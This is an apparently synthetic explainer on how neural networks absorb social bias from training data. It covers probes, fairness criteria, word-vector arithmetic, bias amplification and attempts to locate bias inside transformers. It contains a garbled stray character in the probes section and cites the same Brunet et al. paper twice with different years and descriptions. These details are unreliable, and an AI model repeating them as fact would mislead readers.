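# How neural networks absorb bias from training data, and why it is hard to remove from what they have learned

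## What it means for a network to encode bias

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Networks that handle language learn from text written by people, and that text carries social patterns. For example, more of the nurses it mentions are women, and more of the surgeons are men. The network learns these patterns during training, and they can affect how it sorts job applicants or answers a question. Over the past decade, researchers have developed many methods for removing these patterns, known together as debiasing, but they have often found that patterns they thought they had removed were still there. Part of the trouble is that people use the word "bias" for several different properties of a network.

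### A network that reads biographies

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a task that many later experiments reuse. The researchers collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each opens with a sentence that names the person's profession, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse." The researchers removed that sentence and trained classifiers to predict the profession, one of 28, from the rest. The number of biographies per profession ranges from 1,406 for rappers to 118,400 for professors. The dataset has only two gender labels, based on the pronouns in each biography. Those pronouns are probably the subject's own choice, since people usually write such biographies themselves.

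The most complex of their classifiers is a neural network made of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those produced by the layer below. The bottom layer replaces every word with a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The next layer processes the biography forwards and backwards and gives each word a new vector that reflects its neighbours. Another layer computes an attention score for each word and adds the word vectors together, weighted by those scores. The final layer turns the resulting vector, which represents the whole biography, into 28 probabilities, one for each profession.

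The weights, or parameters, are the multipliers inside the layers. Training adjusts them gradually to make the right profession more probable, and afterwards they stay the same for every biography. A representation is the vector that the network computes for one biography before producing its answer. A debiasing method may change either the weights or the representations.

### Four properties called bias

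A network can contain a stereotyped association between concepts. In the biography network, the association would be in the word vectors, and the usual test compares their directions. The quantity cos(man, surgeon) − cos(woman, surgeon) is positive when the vector for "surgeon" is closer in direction to "man" than to "woman". Models that generate text show associations in what they write. In *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), the language model Apertus-8B-Base completed the sentence "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a". For female names, it assigned a probability of about 18% to "nurse" and about 16% to "teacher". For male names, it produced "professional", followed by soccer player or musician.

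A different property is that a protected attribute, meaning one that a decision is not supposed to depend on, such as gender, race or age, can be read from the representation. Someone who had only the vectors, and not the biographies, could then predict each person's gender better than by guessing.

The output can also depend on the attribute. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he", leaving every other word unchanged. The network then predicted a different profession for 4.6% of the biographies. A simpler classifier, which averages the word vectors, did so for 12.2%.

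Finally, error rates can differ between groups. The simplest classifier in the study, which uses only the presence or absence of words, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter who used it to search for surgeons would find a smaller share of women than the data contains.

A network can encode an association without using it in its predictions. For example, the vector for "nurse" might lean towards "she", but this would change no prediction if the later layers used only phrases like "weight loss surgery". Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, found a similar pattern in recent language models, using Chilean surnames that suggest social class. Eight models were asked to distribute 100 points across possible schools and universities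 for each surname. Seven gave high-status institutions significantly more points for elite surnames than for common ones, by up to 62 points. The same eight models then scored applicants whose files differed only in the name. For five of them, the effect of an elite surname was negligible, within a tenth of a standard deviation, and results for the other three were imprecise or borderline.

Gender might also be readable from some of the numbers in a representation but have no effect on the output, because the final layer multiplies those numbers by zero. Chen and Xiao (2026) report in *Beyond the Name* that language models identified the cultural background of invented job applicants about three-quarters of the time, but that any common effect on suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100. Their measures were too coarse to rule out faint effects.

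A network can also depend on gendered words without having a higher error rate for one gender. If those words cause it to misclassify five more women in every hundred and five more men in every hundred, its error rates stay equal. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw signs of this in their network, which gave attention to the word "women" even in professions where it did about equally well on men and women.

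A network can also perform worse for a group without responding to words that identify the group. If female surgeons more often work in specialties that are rare in the training data, a network that ignores gendered words would still fail to recognize more of them as surgeons. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, mention dyslexic writers, whose spelling varies more. A model may perform worse for them even if the training data represent them in proportion to their numbers.

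Their main argument is a thought experiment about a model that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. Four groups live in the north, east, south and west. Southerners use the word "northern" when they complain and northerners never use it, so the model learns that "northern" is negative. If an engineer removes that association to be fair to northerners, they gain nothing because they never use the word, and the model gets worse at reading southerners. Removing an association helps the group it concerns only if members of that group use the word differently from everyone else.

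In older models, bias in word associations is mostly a poor predictor of bias in applications. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared a word-association test with error gaps in applications and found positive correlations only in very restricted settings. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words in both tests. It found moderate to high correlations for coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to), but little or none for hate-speech detection. Some of the earlier disagreement therefore came from tests that measured different biases. For models that compute word vectors in context, *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) found weak and inconsistent correlations between association scores and task measures, including one based on the biographies.

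### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

Removing a protected attribute such as gender from the input may not keep it from influencing a network's output, because other features, called proxies, can correlate with it. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* gives the example of ZIP code, which can stand in for race in a dataset that has no column for race.

De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, then trained new classifiers to predict gender from what remained, on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 professions. The classifiers reached 65.5% and 68.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The most predictive words left in the text included "women", "husband" and "mother", and the profession network, retrained on the cleaned text, gave more attention to "women" than before.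 The deletion reduced the error gaps and barely changed accuracy on professions. But the gaps still followed the gender make-up of each profession. For the network, the correlation between the share of women in a profession and the women's advantage in recognition fell only from 0.82 to 0.74.

Deleting "husband" as well would not hide the subject's gender, because weak clues add up. Suppose the odds start even, and three otherwise unrelated clues are each twice as common in women's biographies as in men's. One clue makes the odds 2 to 1 that the subject is a woman, a probability of 67%. All three make the odds 8 to 1, or 89%.

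In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how clues add up in a current language model, Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote résumés without names and added details typical of men or women in Singapore. The model's score for identifying gender (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 with no such details, and adding the applicant's languages did not change it. The score rose to 0.77 when the résumé listed activities such as a robotics club, to 0.86 with volunteering and to 0.98 with hobbies. For ethnicity, the languages alone were nearly enough. Redacting them may not be enough to hide an applicant's background, because Chen and Xiao kept the language line identical in all their résumés and the models still inferred background from the remaining prose.

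Writing style can act as a proxy even when no single fact does. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways. One version used wording more common among women (hedges, "isn't it?", "we" instead of "I"), and the other used wording more common among men. Across four models, the women's wording tended to get plainer, less formal replies. Signing the request with a man's or a woman's name had no such effect, so a filter that removed names would not have removed the difference.

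### Probes, chance level and leakage

To find out whether an attribute can be read from a representation, researchers train a separate classifier called a probe. They freeze the trained network, run biographies through it and keep the vectors it produces. They then train the probe to predict gender from the vectors and test it on biographies it has not seen. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and predicts gender by whether the sum is above or below a threshold. Other probes are small neural networks, which can detect more complicated patterns.

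A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. With equal numbers of men and women, the chance level is 50%. Among the surgeons in the biography test data it is 85.4%, so a probe that was right 85% of the time there would do no better than always guessing the more common gender.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) defines an attribute as leaked if a classifier can predict it from the representation better than chance, and as guarded if no such classifier can be trained. Leakage is the amount by which a probe beats chance. In practice, "guarded" needs to be qualified by the型 of probe, since a nonlinear probe may still predict an attribute that is guarded against every linear one. A probe trained from scratch after debiasing is called an attacker,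 as opposed to an adversary, which is trained together with the network.

A result near chance can also come from a weak test. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor who probes one model three times. The measure of success is AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random example from one group above a random example from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The auditor gets 1.0 on sentence pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", and 0.70 on ordinary text, where seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute. On a hundred sentences with sparser demographic markers, the auditor gets 0.55, which could be luck.

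Arithmetic explains most of that fall. If 70% of the sentences in each group are unmarked and we draw one from each, both are unmarked in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of draws, and the probe can only guess. Even a perfect probe can therefore score no higher than 1 − 0.49/2, or about 0.76, whatever the model contains. Hai and Li also derive how much data a conclusive audit needs, and find that halving the share of marked sentences means the auditor needs about four times as many sentences. An audit with less data than that should be reported as underpowered, not as a finding that the model is unbiased.

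### Two criteria for fair outputs

Researchers use probes to look for bias in a network's representations. For its outputs, the two criteria that matter most here are demographic parity and equalized odds. A model satisfies demographic parity when it gives each outcome equally often to every group. It satisfies equalized odds when its true positive rate and false positive rate are the same for every group. For the label "surgeon", the true positive rate is the share of actual surgeons who get the label, and the false positive rate is the share of non-surgeons who get it.

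The counts below are invented. Two models label the biographies of 100 male and 100 female doctors. Of these doctors, 60 men and 20 women are surgeons.

| Model | Group | Surgeons labelled "surgeon" | Other doctors labelled "surgeon" | All labelled "surgeon" | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Men | 48 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 52% | 80% | 10% |
| A | Women | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 24% | 80% | 10% |
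| B | Men | 36 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| B | Women | 18 of 20 | 22 of 80 | 40% | 90% | 27.5% |

Model A satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity, and model B does the opposite. No useful model could satisfy both for these doctors. If both groups have the same true positive rate T and false positive rate F, the shares labelled "surgeon" differ by (T − F) times the difference in the actual share of surgeons. For model A that is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, the difference between 24% and 52%. The labelled shares are equal only if the groups contain equal shares of surgeons or if T equals F, and a model with T equal to F is no more likely to label a surgeon "surgeon" than to label another doctor one.

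If no classifier of any kind can recover gender from a representation, the model's predictions satisfy demographic parity, because whatever the final layer computes from that representation is equally uninformative about gender. The predictions can still violate equalized odds, as Model B's do. Half of the people it labels "surgeon" are men, and so are half of those it does not, so a probe given only its output would score 50% on gender. Yet the model misses 40% of the male surgeons and 10% of the female ones.

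### The two collections of tweets

Much of the work on adversarial debiasing uses tweets instead of biographies. The DIAL corpus (short for "dialectal") comes from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), for which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor gathered 59.2 million location-tagged tweets from 2.8 million users in the United States. The users weren't asked their race, so they looked up the racial make-up of the census area each tweet came from, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people, and fitted a statistical model that combined this with the words in the tweets. Blodgett and colleagues call the location figures a "rough proxy" and point out that not all African-Americans speak African-American English and not all its speakers are African-American.

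Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets that this model assigned to African-American or to white English with more than 80% confidence, and used the two dialects as proxies for Black and white authors. The race labels in DIAL are therefore not self-reported, and the experiments strictly show leakage of dialect. The labels also depend partly on the same words that a network later reads, which makes "race" unusually easy to predict. A network trained directly to predict it reached 83.9% accuracy.

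The networks in the DIAL experiments learn one of two harmless tasks. They predict either whether a tweet originally contained happy or unhappy emojis (sentiment) or whether it addressed another user (mention), after Elazar and Goldberg had removed the emojis and user mentions. The data are balanced, so race does not help predict the right answer, and chance accuracy is 50% for sentiment, mention and race. Even so, after a network had trained on sentiment alone, a probe recovered the race label from its representations with 64.5% accuracy, a leakage of 14.5 points above chance.

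PAN16 has far fewer authors. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*, by Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, lists 428 English-language Twitter users, half of them women, with up to 1,000 tweets each (Elazar and Goldberg count 436). Annotators found each user's LinkedIn profile and took the age from a birth date or, more often, estimated it from the year a degree began. They judged gender from the name and photograph. Elazar and Goldberg merged the five age bands into two, 18–34 and 35 or over, and used only the mention task. Probes recovered gender with 60.1% accuracy and age with 59.4%, so leakage was lower than on DIAL.

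## How training puts the bias of the data into the weights

Training begins with random weights, which hold no social patterns. The network learns these patterns because they help reduce its error on the training data. Word vectors show this most directly, because the target that training pushes them towards can be written as a one-line formula.

### From word counts to word vectors

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, described a widely used way of computing word vectors. It starts from a table of counts, in which the entry X(i, j) is the number of times word j appears near word i in a large collection of text. Each word gets two vectors, w for when it is the central word and c for when it is a neighbour. It also gets two constants, b and d, which can absorb how common the word is overall. Training adjusts all of these numbers until, for every pair of words that occur together,

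w(i) · c(j) + b(i) + d(j) ≈ ln X(i, j)

The dot product w · c multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is a weighted sum of the squared differences between the two sides. Each pair's weight is (X/100)^0.75 when its count X is below 100 and 1 otherwise, so rare pairs, whose counts are noisy, contribute less to the loss.

Take an invented collection in which "nurse" occurs near "she" 90 times and near "he" 10 times. A perfect fit requires the left-hand side to equal ln 90 for "she" and ln 10 for "he". Subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant for "nurse":

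w(nurse) · [c(she) − c(he)] + d(she) − d(he) = ln 90 − ln 10 = ln 9 ≈ 2.20

If "she" and "he" have equal constants, the vectors must carry the whole difference. The constants may differ, for example because one pronoun is more common, but they cannot absorb what is particular to nurses, since "she" has the same constant next to every word. If "surgeon" occurs near "she" 20 times and near "he" 80 times, its equation has −ln 4 on the right-hand side. Subtracting it from the equation for "nurse" leaves no constants at all:

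[w(nurse) − w(surgeon)] · [c(she) − c(he)] = ln 9 + ln 4 = ln 36 ≈ 3.58

The vectors for the two professions must therefore differ along the line from "he" to "she", an example of what debiasing researchers call a gender direction. In practice the fit is only approximate, because a few hundred numbers per word have to match many counts.

Training reaches this fit in small steps. For every word whose count the current numbers underestimate, each step adds some of that word's neighbour vector to the vector for "nurse". The amount added is proportional to the error times the weight. If all predictions start near zero, the errors are ln 90 ≈ 4.50 for "she" and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for "he", and the weights are 0.92 and 0.18. The first step therefore adds about ten times as much of the "she" vector as of the "he" vector.

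The same procedure produces the knowledge that makes word vectors useful. In a collection of 6 billion words, Pennington and colleagues found "solid" 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and the vectors encode this ratio the same way they encode the one for nurses. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) concluded that an algorithm alone could not remove prejudice. They argued that prejudice differs from other regularities only in its harmful consequences, which are not in the counts.

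### Association tests on word vectors

The final version of that paper, by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, measured such associations in GloVe vectors that Pennington and colleagues had already trained on 840 billion words of web text. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) extends the comparison of directions in the previous section from single words to lists. It uses two lists of target words, such as science words X and arts words Y, and two lists of attribute words, such as male words A and female words B. The association of one target word w is

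s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size is the average of s over X minus its average over Y, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the target words. Its maximum is 2. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the test shuffles the target words between X and Y many times and counts how often the difference is larger than the original one.

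Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. People who sort faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do are taken to associate flowers with pleasantness. The vectors reproduced every such association that the researchers tried, including these:

| Targets | Attributes | Effect size in people | Effect size in vectors |
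|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European-American names, African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male words, female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male words, female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The values in the two columns agree in direction, but their sizes are not comparable because one column reflects variation in people's reaction times and the other variation between words.

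Some of what the vectors contain is accurate. Across 50 occupations, the association of the occupation's name with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in it who were women in 2015. The vectors also absorbed a link between African-American names and unpleasant words from the same text, but this link describes no such fact about the people who have those names. It could matter in hiring. In an earlier field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names, and those with European-American names were 50% more likely to lead to an interview. Caliskan and colleagues tested the vectors for the names from that experiment and found the same link, with an effect size of 1.50.

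### Why a classifier uses a proxy

A classifier has a different target, the right label, but using group membership can lower its loss in much the same way. In an invented set of past job applicants, everyone belongs to either group A or group B, and half are labeled "suitable". Of the suitable applicants, 90% passed a skill test and 80% belong to group A. Of the unsuitable ones, 10% passed and 20% belong to group A. Among applicants with the same label, test result and group are independent.

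The odds that an applicant is suitable start at 1 to 1. Passing the test multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and failing divides them by 9. Belonging to group A multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and belonging to group B divides them by 4. Multiplying odds means adding their logarithms, so a classifier that codes the two features as +1 and −1 has the lowest possible loss when it gives the test a weight of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and the group a weight of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. It then produces these probabilities:

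| Skill test | Group | Odds of "suitable" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | A | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| Passed | B | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Failed | A | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Failed | B | 1 to 36 | 3% |

The usual loss for a classifier is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. The lowest achievable loss is 0.325 if the classifier uses only the test, and 0.252, or 22% lower, if it also uses the group. Training will therefore give the group a weight unless something prevents it.

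With a cut-off at 50%, using the group does not improve the classifier's accuracy, because it follows the skill test in all four rows and is right 90% of the time either way. But if the classifier uses the group, an employer who set the cut-off at 75% would interview everyone from group A who passed the test and nobody from group B.

The calculation is the same whether members of group A really did better or past managers rated them too generously. It also applies to proxies. If the data had no column for the group but listed a hobby that matched the label 70% of the time, again independently of the test, the hobby would get a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A feature that matched the label half the time would get a weight of ln 1 = 0, although a network can still store an attribute that does not help predict the label, as the probes on balanced tweets showed.

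### Easy features come first

Training reaches those weights if it runs for long enough. During training, a network learns some features much sooner than others. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network comes to rely on an easily extracted feature that happens to predict the label, instead of the harder feature that the task is about.

In the hiring example, single words might reveal an applicant's group, so that the group reaches the final layer as +1 or −1. Skill is spread over the whole application and at first reaches that layer as only +0.1 or −0.1. If both weights start at zero, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the error, which is 0.3 for the group and 0.04 for skill. Because the skill signal is also ten times weaker, the group now moves the prediction 75 times as far as skill does.

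The group weight's early lead also slows the learning of skill. Once the group's weight reaches ln 4, the error is smaller, so the push on the skill weight is 36% weaker than at the start. The skill weight must grow to 10 × ln 9 ≈ 22 for skill to have its proper influence. If the engineers stop training early or penalize large weights, the network will rely too little on skill and too much on the group.

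Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested this on images, where they could control how easy the group was to recognise. They took standard collections of small pictures, divided the categories at random into a positive and a negative class, and inverted some of the pictures to create two groups, inverted and ordinary. Inversion was unrelated to what a picture showed, but they could make it as common as they liked in either class. When the group was easier to recognise than the class, the networks relied on it heavily early in training, and their predictions were much more skewed than the data, but when the class was easier, the early predictions were less skewed than the data.

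### When predictions are more skewed than the data

*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, defines bias amplification as the bias in a trained model minus the bias in its training data. A model that repeats a skew exactly has zero amplification, however unfair the skew is. Hall and colleagues measured amplification for each combination of group and class, then averaged the results. For combinations that occur in the data more often than chance, amplification is the rate at which the model predicts the class for that group minus the true rate. For combinations that occur less often than chance, the sign is reversed.

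The hiring example shows how a classifier can amplify a skew even when its probabilities are right. In the data, 80% of group A and 20% of group B are suitable. A classifier with a cut-off at 50% follows the skill test, so it labels 74% of group A and 26% of group B "suitable", a smaller gap than in the data. With a worse test, which agrees with the label only 75% of the time, the test's weight is ln 3, less than the group's ln 4, so the group decides every case. The classifier then labels everyone in group A "suitable" and nobody in group B, for an amplification of 20 percentage points. The probabilities it gives to members of group A still average exactly 80%. The extra skew comes from the cut-off, which gives the same label to everyone whose probability is above 50%, however far above it is.

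The experiments with inverted pictures fit this account. Hall and colleagues found that networks amplified bias mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. The networks consistently amplified the bias at intermediate levels, but not when the data had no bias. On the simpler pictures, they also didn't amplify it when the group determined the class completely, since no model can exceed a perfect correlation.

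Very small networks amplified bias most, probably because they could learn little besides the inversion. Amplification fell as networks grew and then rose again, which the researchers attribute to large networks using the group to become more confident in answers they already have. The penalty on large weights that minimised amplification was almost three times the one that maximised accuracy, so an engineer who tunes only for accuracy may get more bias than necessary.

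In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) use the term differently. They compare a single model trained on two groups with two separate models, each trained on one group. Bias amplification occurs when the difference in test error between the groups is larger for the single model than for the separate ones.

A small example shows how this can happen even if both groups are equally large. Suppose the outcome is 1 times some feature in the first group and 2 times that feature in the second, and the feature has a variance of 2 in the first group and 1 in the second. With plenty of data, separate models learn both multipliers and make almost no avoidable errors. A joint model has only one multiplier, and least squares sets it to (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/3 = 4/3, which is closer to the first group's multiplier because the feature varies more in that group.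 The average squared error is then 2/9 in the first group and 4/9 in the second.

Subramonian and colleagues derived exact error formulas for a version of this problem with many features, in the limit of very large datasets and models. They found that having more features than training examples can amplify bias in models with many parameters, that some error gaps remain however large the model becomes, and that a particular penalty or training time may best avoid amplification. The last finding agrees with the experiments on pictures. But the formulas describe a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, and the researchers caution that amplification may work differently in real networks.

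### Changing the data and watching the result

A skew in the data could correlate with a skew in the model without causing it. A stronger test is to change the training text and retrain the model.

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much each document contributed to the WEAT score of GloVe vectors. Retraining without each document in turn would take far too long. Instead, the method subtracts a document's co-occurrence counts from the corpus totals, then calculates how far the vectors of the test words would move to fit the new counts if everything else stayed fixed. It uses influence functions, a statistical technique for predicting how a fitted model changes when a few data points change.

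*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet et al., 2019) estimates how much each training document raises or lowers the bias of the resulting word vectors. In vectors trained on twenty years of *New York Times* articles, the association of science with men and arts with women had an effect size of 1.14. Most articles had almost no estimated influence on this bias. The articles that raised it most were largely about male scientists and engineers, and included obituaries and a list of new members of an academy of sciences. An article about the "glass ceiling" for women in astronomy was among those that lowered it most. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms. These articles could still have an effect because words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors.

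Two training runs on identical text differ by more than the effect of removing one document, so Brunet and colleagues tested their estimates by removing sets of documents and retraining. The estimates predicted the measured changes very well (r² of at least 0.985). Removing a set that the method had picked changed the bias significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for randomly chosen sets. Removing 0.07% of the articles was enough to reverse the association. In vectors from another algorithm, word2vec, removing the 10,000 most influential articles, less than 1% of the collection, cut the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11.

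These results show that the bias came from the text, but the reversal also exposes a weakness in the test. Many of the influential articles contained "hers" or words about astronomy, which were the rarest in their lists. GloVe fits word vectors to the logarithm of co-occurrence counts, so deleting two of 90 co-occurrences lowers the target by ln(90/88) ≈ 0.02, while deleting two of three lowers it by ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A few articles can move a rare word's vector a long way, and WEAT averages over short lists in which rare words count as much as common ones. Someone could remove those articles to produce a good score while leaving most of the associations in place.

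*Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) extended this kind of tracing to deep networks, including cases where the bias test differs from the training task. Researchers have also directly changed the training text of large language models. *Pythia* (2023) released models of eight sizes, along with their training text, its exact order and 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for each model. For four of the sizes, the researchers repeated the last 7% of training from a checkpoint, using the same text in the same order but replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For one of those four, they also repeated the last 21% this way.

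In every case the models became less likely to match pronouns to professions in the stereotyped way. The largest of the four, with 6.9 billion weights, went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. A second test, which compares the probabilities of stereotyped and less stereotyped sentences, also showed less gender bias, although its results fluctuated during training. The models' language ability hardly changed.

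Since nothing else differed between the runs, the pronouns must have caused the change. The experiment doesn't show what a balanced collection would do, because the altered stretch had no masculine pronouns. It does suggest that text seen late in training has more influence than its share of the total. If "surgeon" appeared with "she" 20 times for every 80 times with "he" in the first 93% of the text, and only with "she" in the last 7%, the overall ratio would still be about 26 to 74. A model that fitted the total counts would have kept its stereotype.

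### Bias during the pretraining of language models

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tracked bias through more than 780 checkpoints of open models. Their tests use pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

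In OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion weights, the score rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was acquiring basic language ability, and then stayed fairly stable. To see whether word counts could explain this, the researchers measured how much more often the words in each sentence pair occur together in the training text than they would by chance. At the start of training, these figures had no relation to the model's preferences. From step 2,000 onwards, the model tended to show a stronger stereotyped preference on pairs with a stronger stereotyped association in the text, even after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. This held for both model families studied and for most types of bias.

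Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the gender split for 220 occupations in training data with the split in text a model generated. In samples from Dolma, the collection used to train the first OLMo models, only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Women's share in these samples was also mostly lower than in American employment statistics. The model's output followed the data closely but was more skewed. On average, the split between male and female was 25 percentage points from even in the data and 35 in the output, equivalent to 75:25 and 85:15.

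Part of that increase may come from the way they counted. In Dolma they counted gendered words in sentences that mention the occupation. In the model's output they counted whole passages and discarded any that mentioned both genders, which can make a majority look larger.

How often words appear together does not fully explain the bias. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) tested 28 models on sentences without strongly gendered words, and most still favoured one pronoun. Selecting the sentences more strictly changed the scores by at most 2.5 points. The cause might be indirect associations, like the synonyms in the newspaper articles, or a general preference for the more common pronoun.

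The overall lean can even go the other way. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the newer OLMo 3 write stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not mention. After pretraining, the model made the worker a woman more often than employment statistics would predict in nearly all of the 84 occupations they checked. The next stage, fine-tuning on example conversations, multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.31. Yet female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in those conversations, and most of the 15 occupations examined closely appeared mainly with men. Some of the rise could be due to the different prompt wording that the two versions of the model required, but one would not have expected the rise from the counts alone.

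Choosing different training text is an uncertain way to reduce bias. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Leaving out text from the discussion site Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both of their tests, but it moved the race scores on the two tests in opposite directions. Mixing two collections in a ratio of three to one gave a higher bias score on one test (63.5%) than either collection alone (61.0% and 61.9%). Chance also affects the scores. Among ten models trained with the same settings but different random seeds, which determine things like the starting weights, the overall score on one test varied by 3.9 points, while the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4.

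## Where the bias sits in a trained network, and what editing those parts does

Rebalancing the training text has uncertain effects, and retraining a large model is expensive. Some researchers therefore look for the parts of a trained model that carry a bias and change only those. They study transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each word of a text and updates it in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from the vectors of other words, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word's vector separately. A neuron is a single number inside a layer, which the model recomputes for every input.

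### Swapping one component at a time

A probe can show that a layer contains information about gender, but not that the model uses it. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses this information by changing one component and measuring how the output changed. The method comes from statistics, where it can separate a drug's own effect from the effect of the aspirin patients take for its side effects.

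In the researchers' worked example, a language model given "The nurse said that" assigns a probability of 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of the swap is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

The next step measures how much of this effect passes through one neuron. The researchers run the "nurse" prompt again, but set that neuron to the value it had for "man" and let the model compute everything after it as usual. If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.21 (an invented figure), the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. The reverse experiment, with "man" in the prompt and the neuron held at its "nurse" value, gives the direct effect, which bypasses the neuron. Vig and colleagues ran these tests on 2,873 prompts, built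 from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions.

To test attention heads, the researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he", recorded how strongly each head linked the pronoun to the other words, and then used those values when the model processed the original sentence.

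The effects were concentrated in a few heads and neurons. In the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, transplanting 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as transplanting all of them. The first six heads selected were all in layers 4 and 5 of the model's 12. Most of the other heads contributed little, and many reduced the effect. A tiny fraction of the neurons also had as much effect as all of them. But when the researchers used "person" and "they" instead of a gendered word and pronoun, the effect was spread much more evenly across the layers. The total effect on the profession prompts was 112 with trained weights and 0.12 with random ones, so the effect came from training.

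Because "man" is male by definition, the swap also carries over the ordinary knowledge that a man is "he". A component with a large effect may therefore represent gender in general rather than specifically a stereotype about nurses.

### Which layers matter

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, tried to separate stereotypes from factual gender. They used professions that people had rated twice from −1 (female) to 1 (male), once for what the word means and once for the stereotype. "Lifeguard" scores 0 for meaning and 0.6 for stereotype. They then fitted this equation to a model's predictions:

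P(he) − P(she) = s × stereotype rating + f × meaning rating + constant

The researchers used causal tracing to find where the two signals are. They added noise to the profession word, which disrupts the model's prediction, then restored the original output of one feed-forward block at one word and fitted the equation to the result. In LLaMA 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, the two regions that stood out were layers 0–5 at the profession word and layers 18–25 at the last word of the prompt, where the model predicts the pronoun. The later region seemed to carry less information about factual gender.

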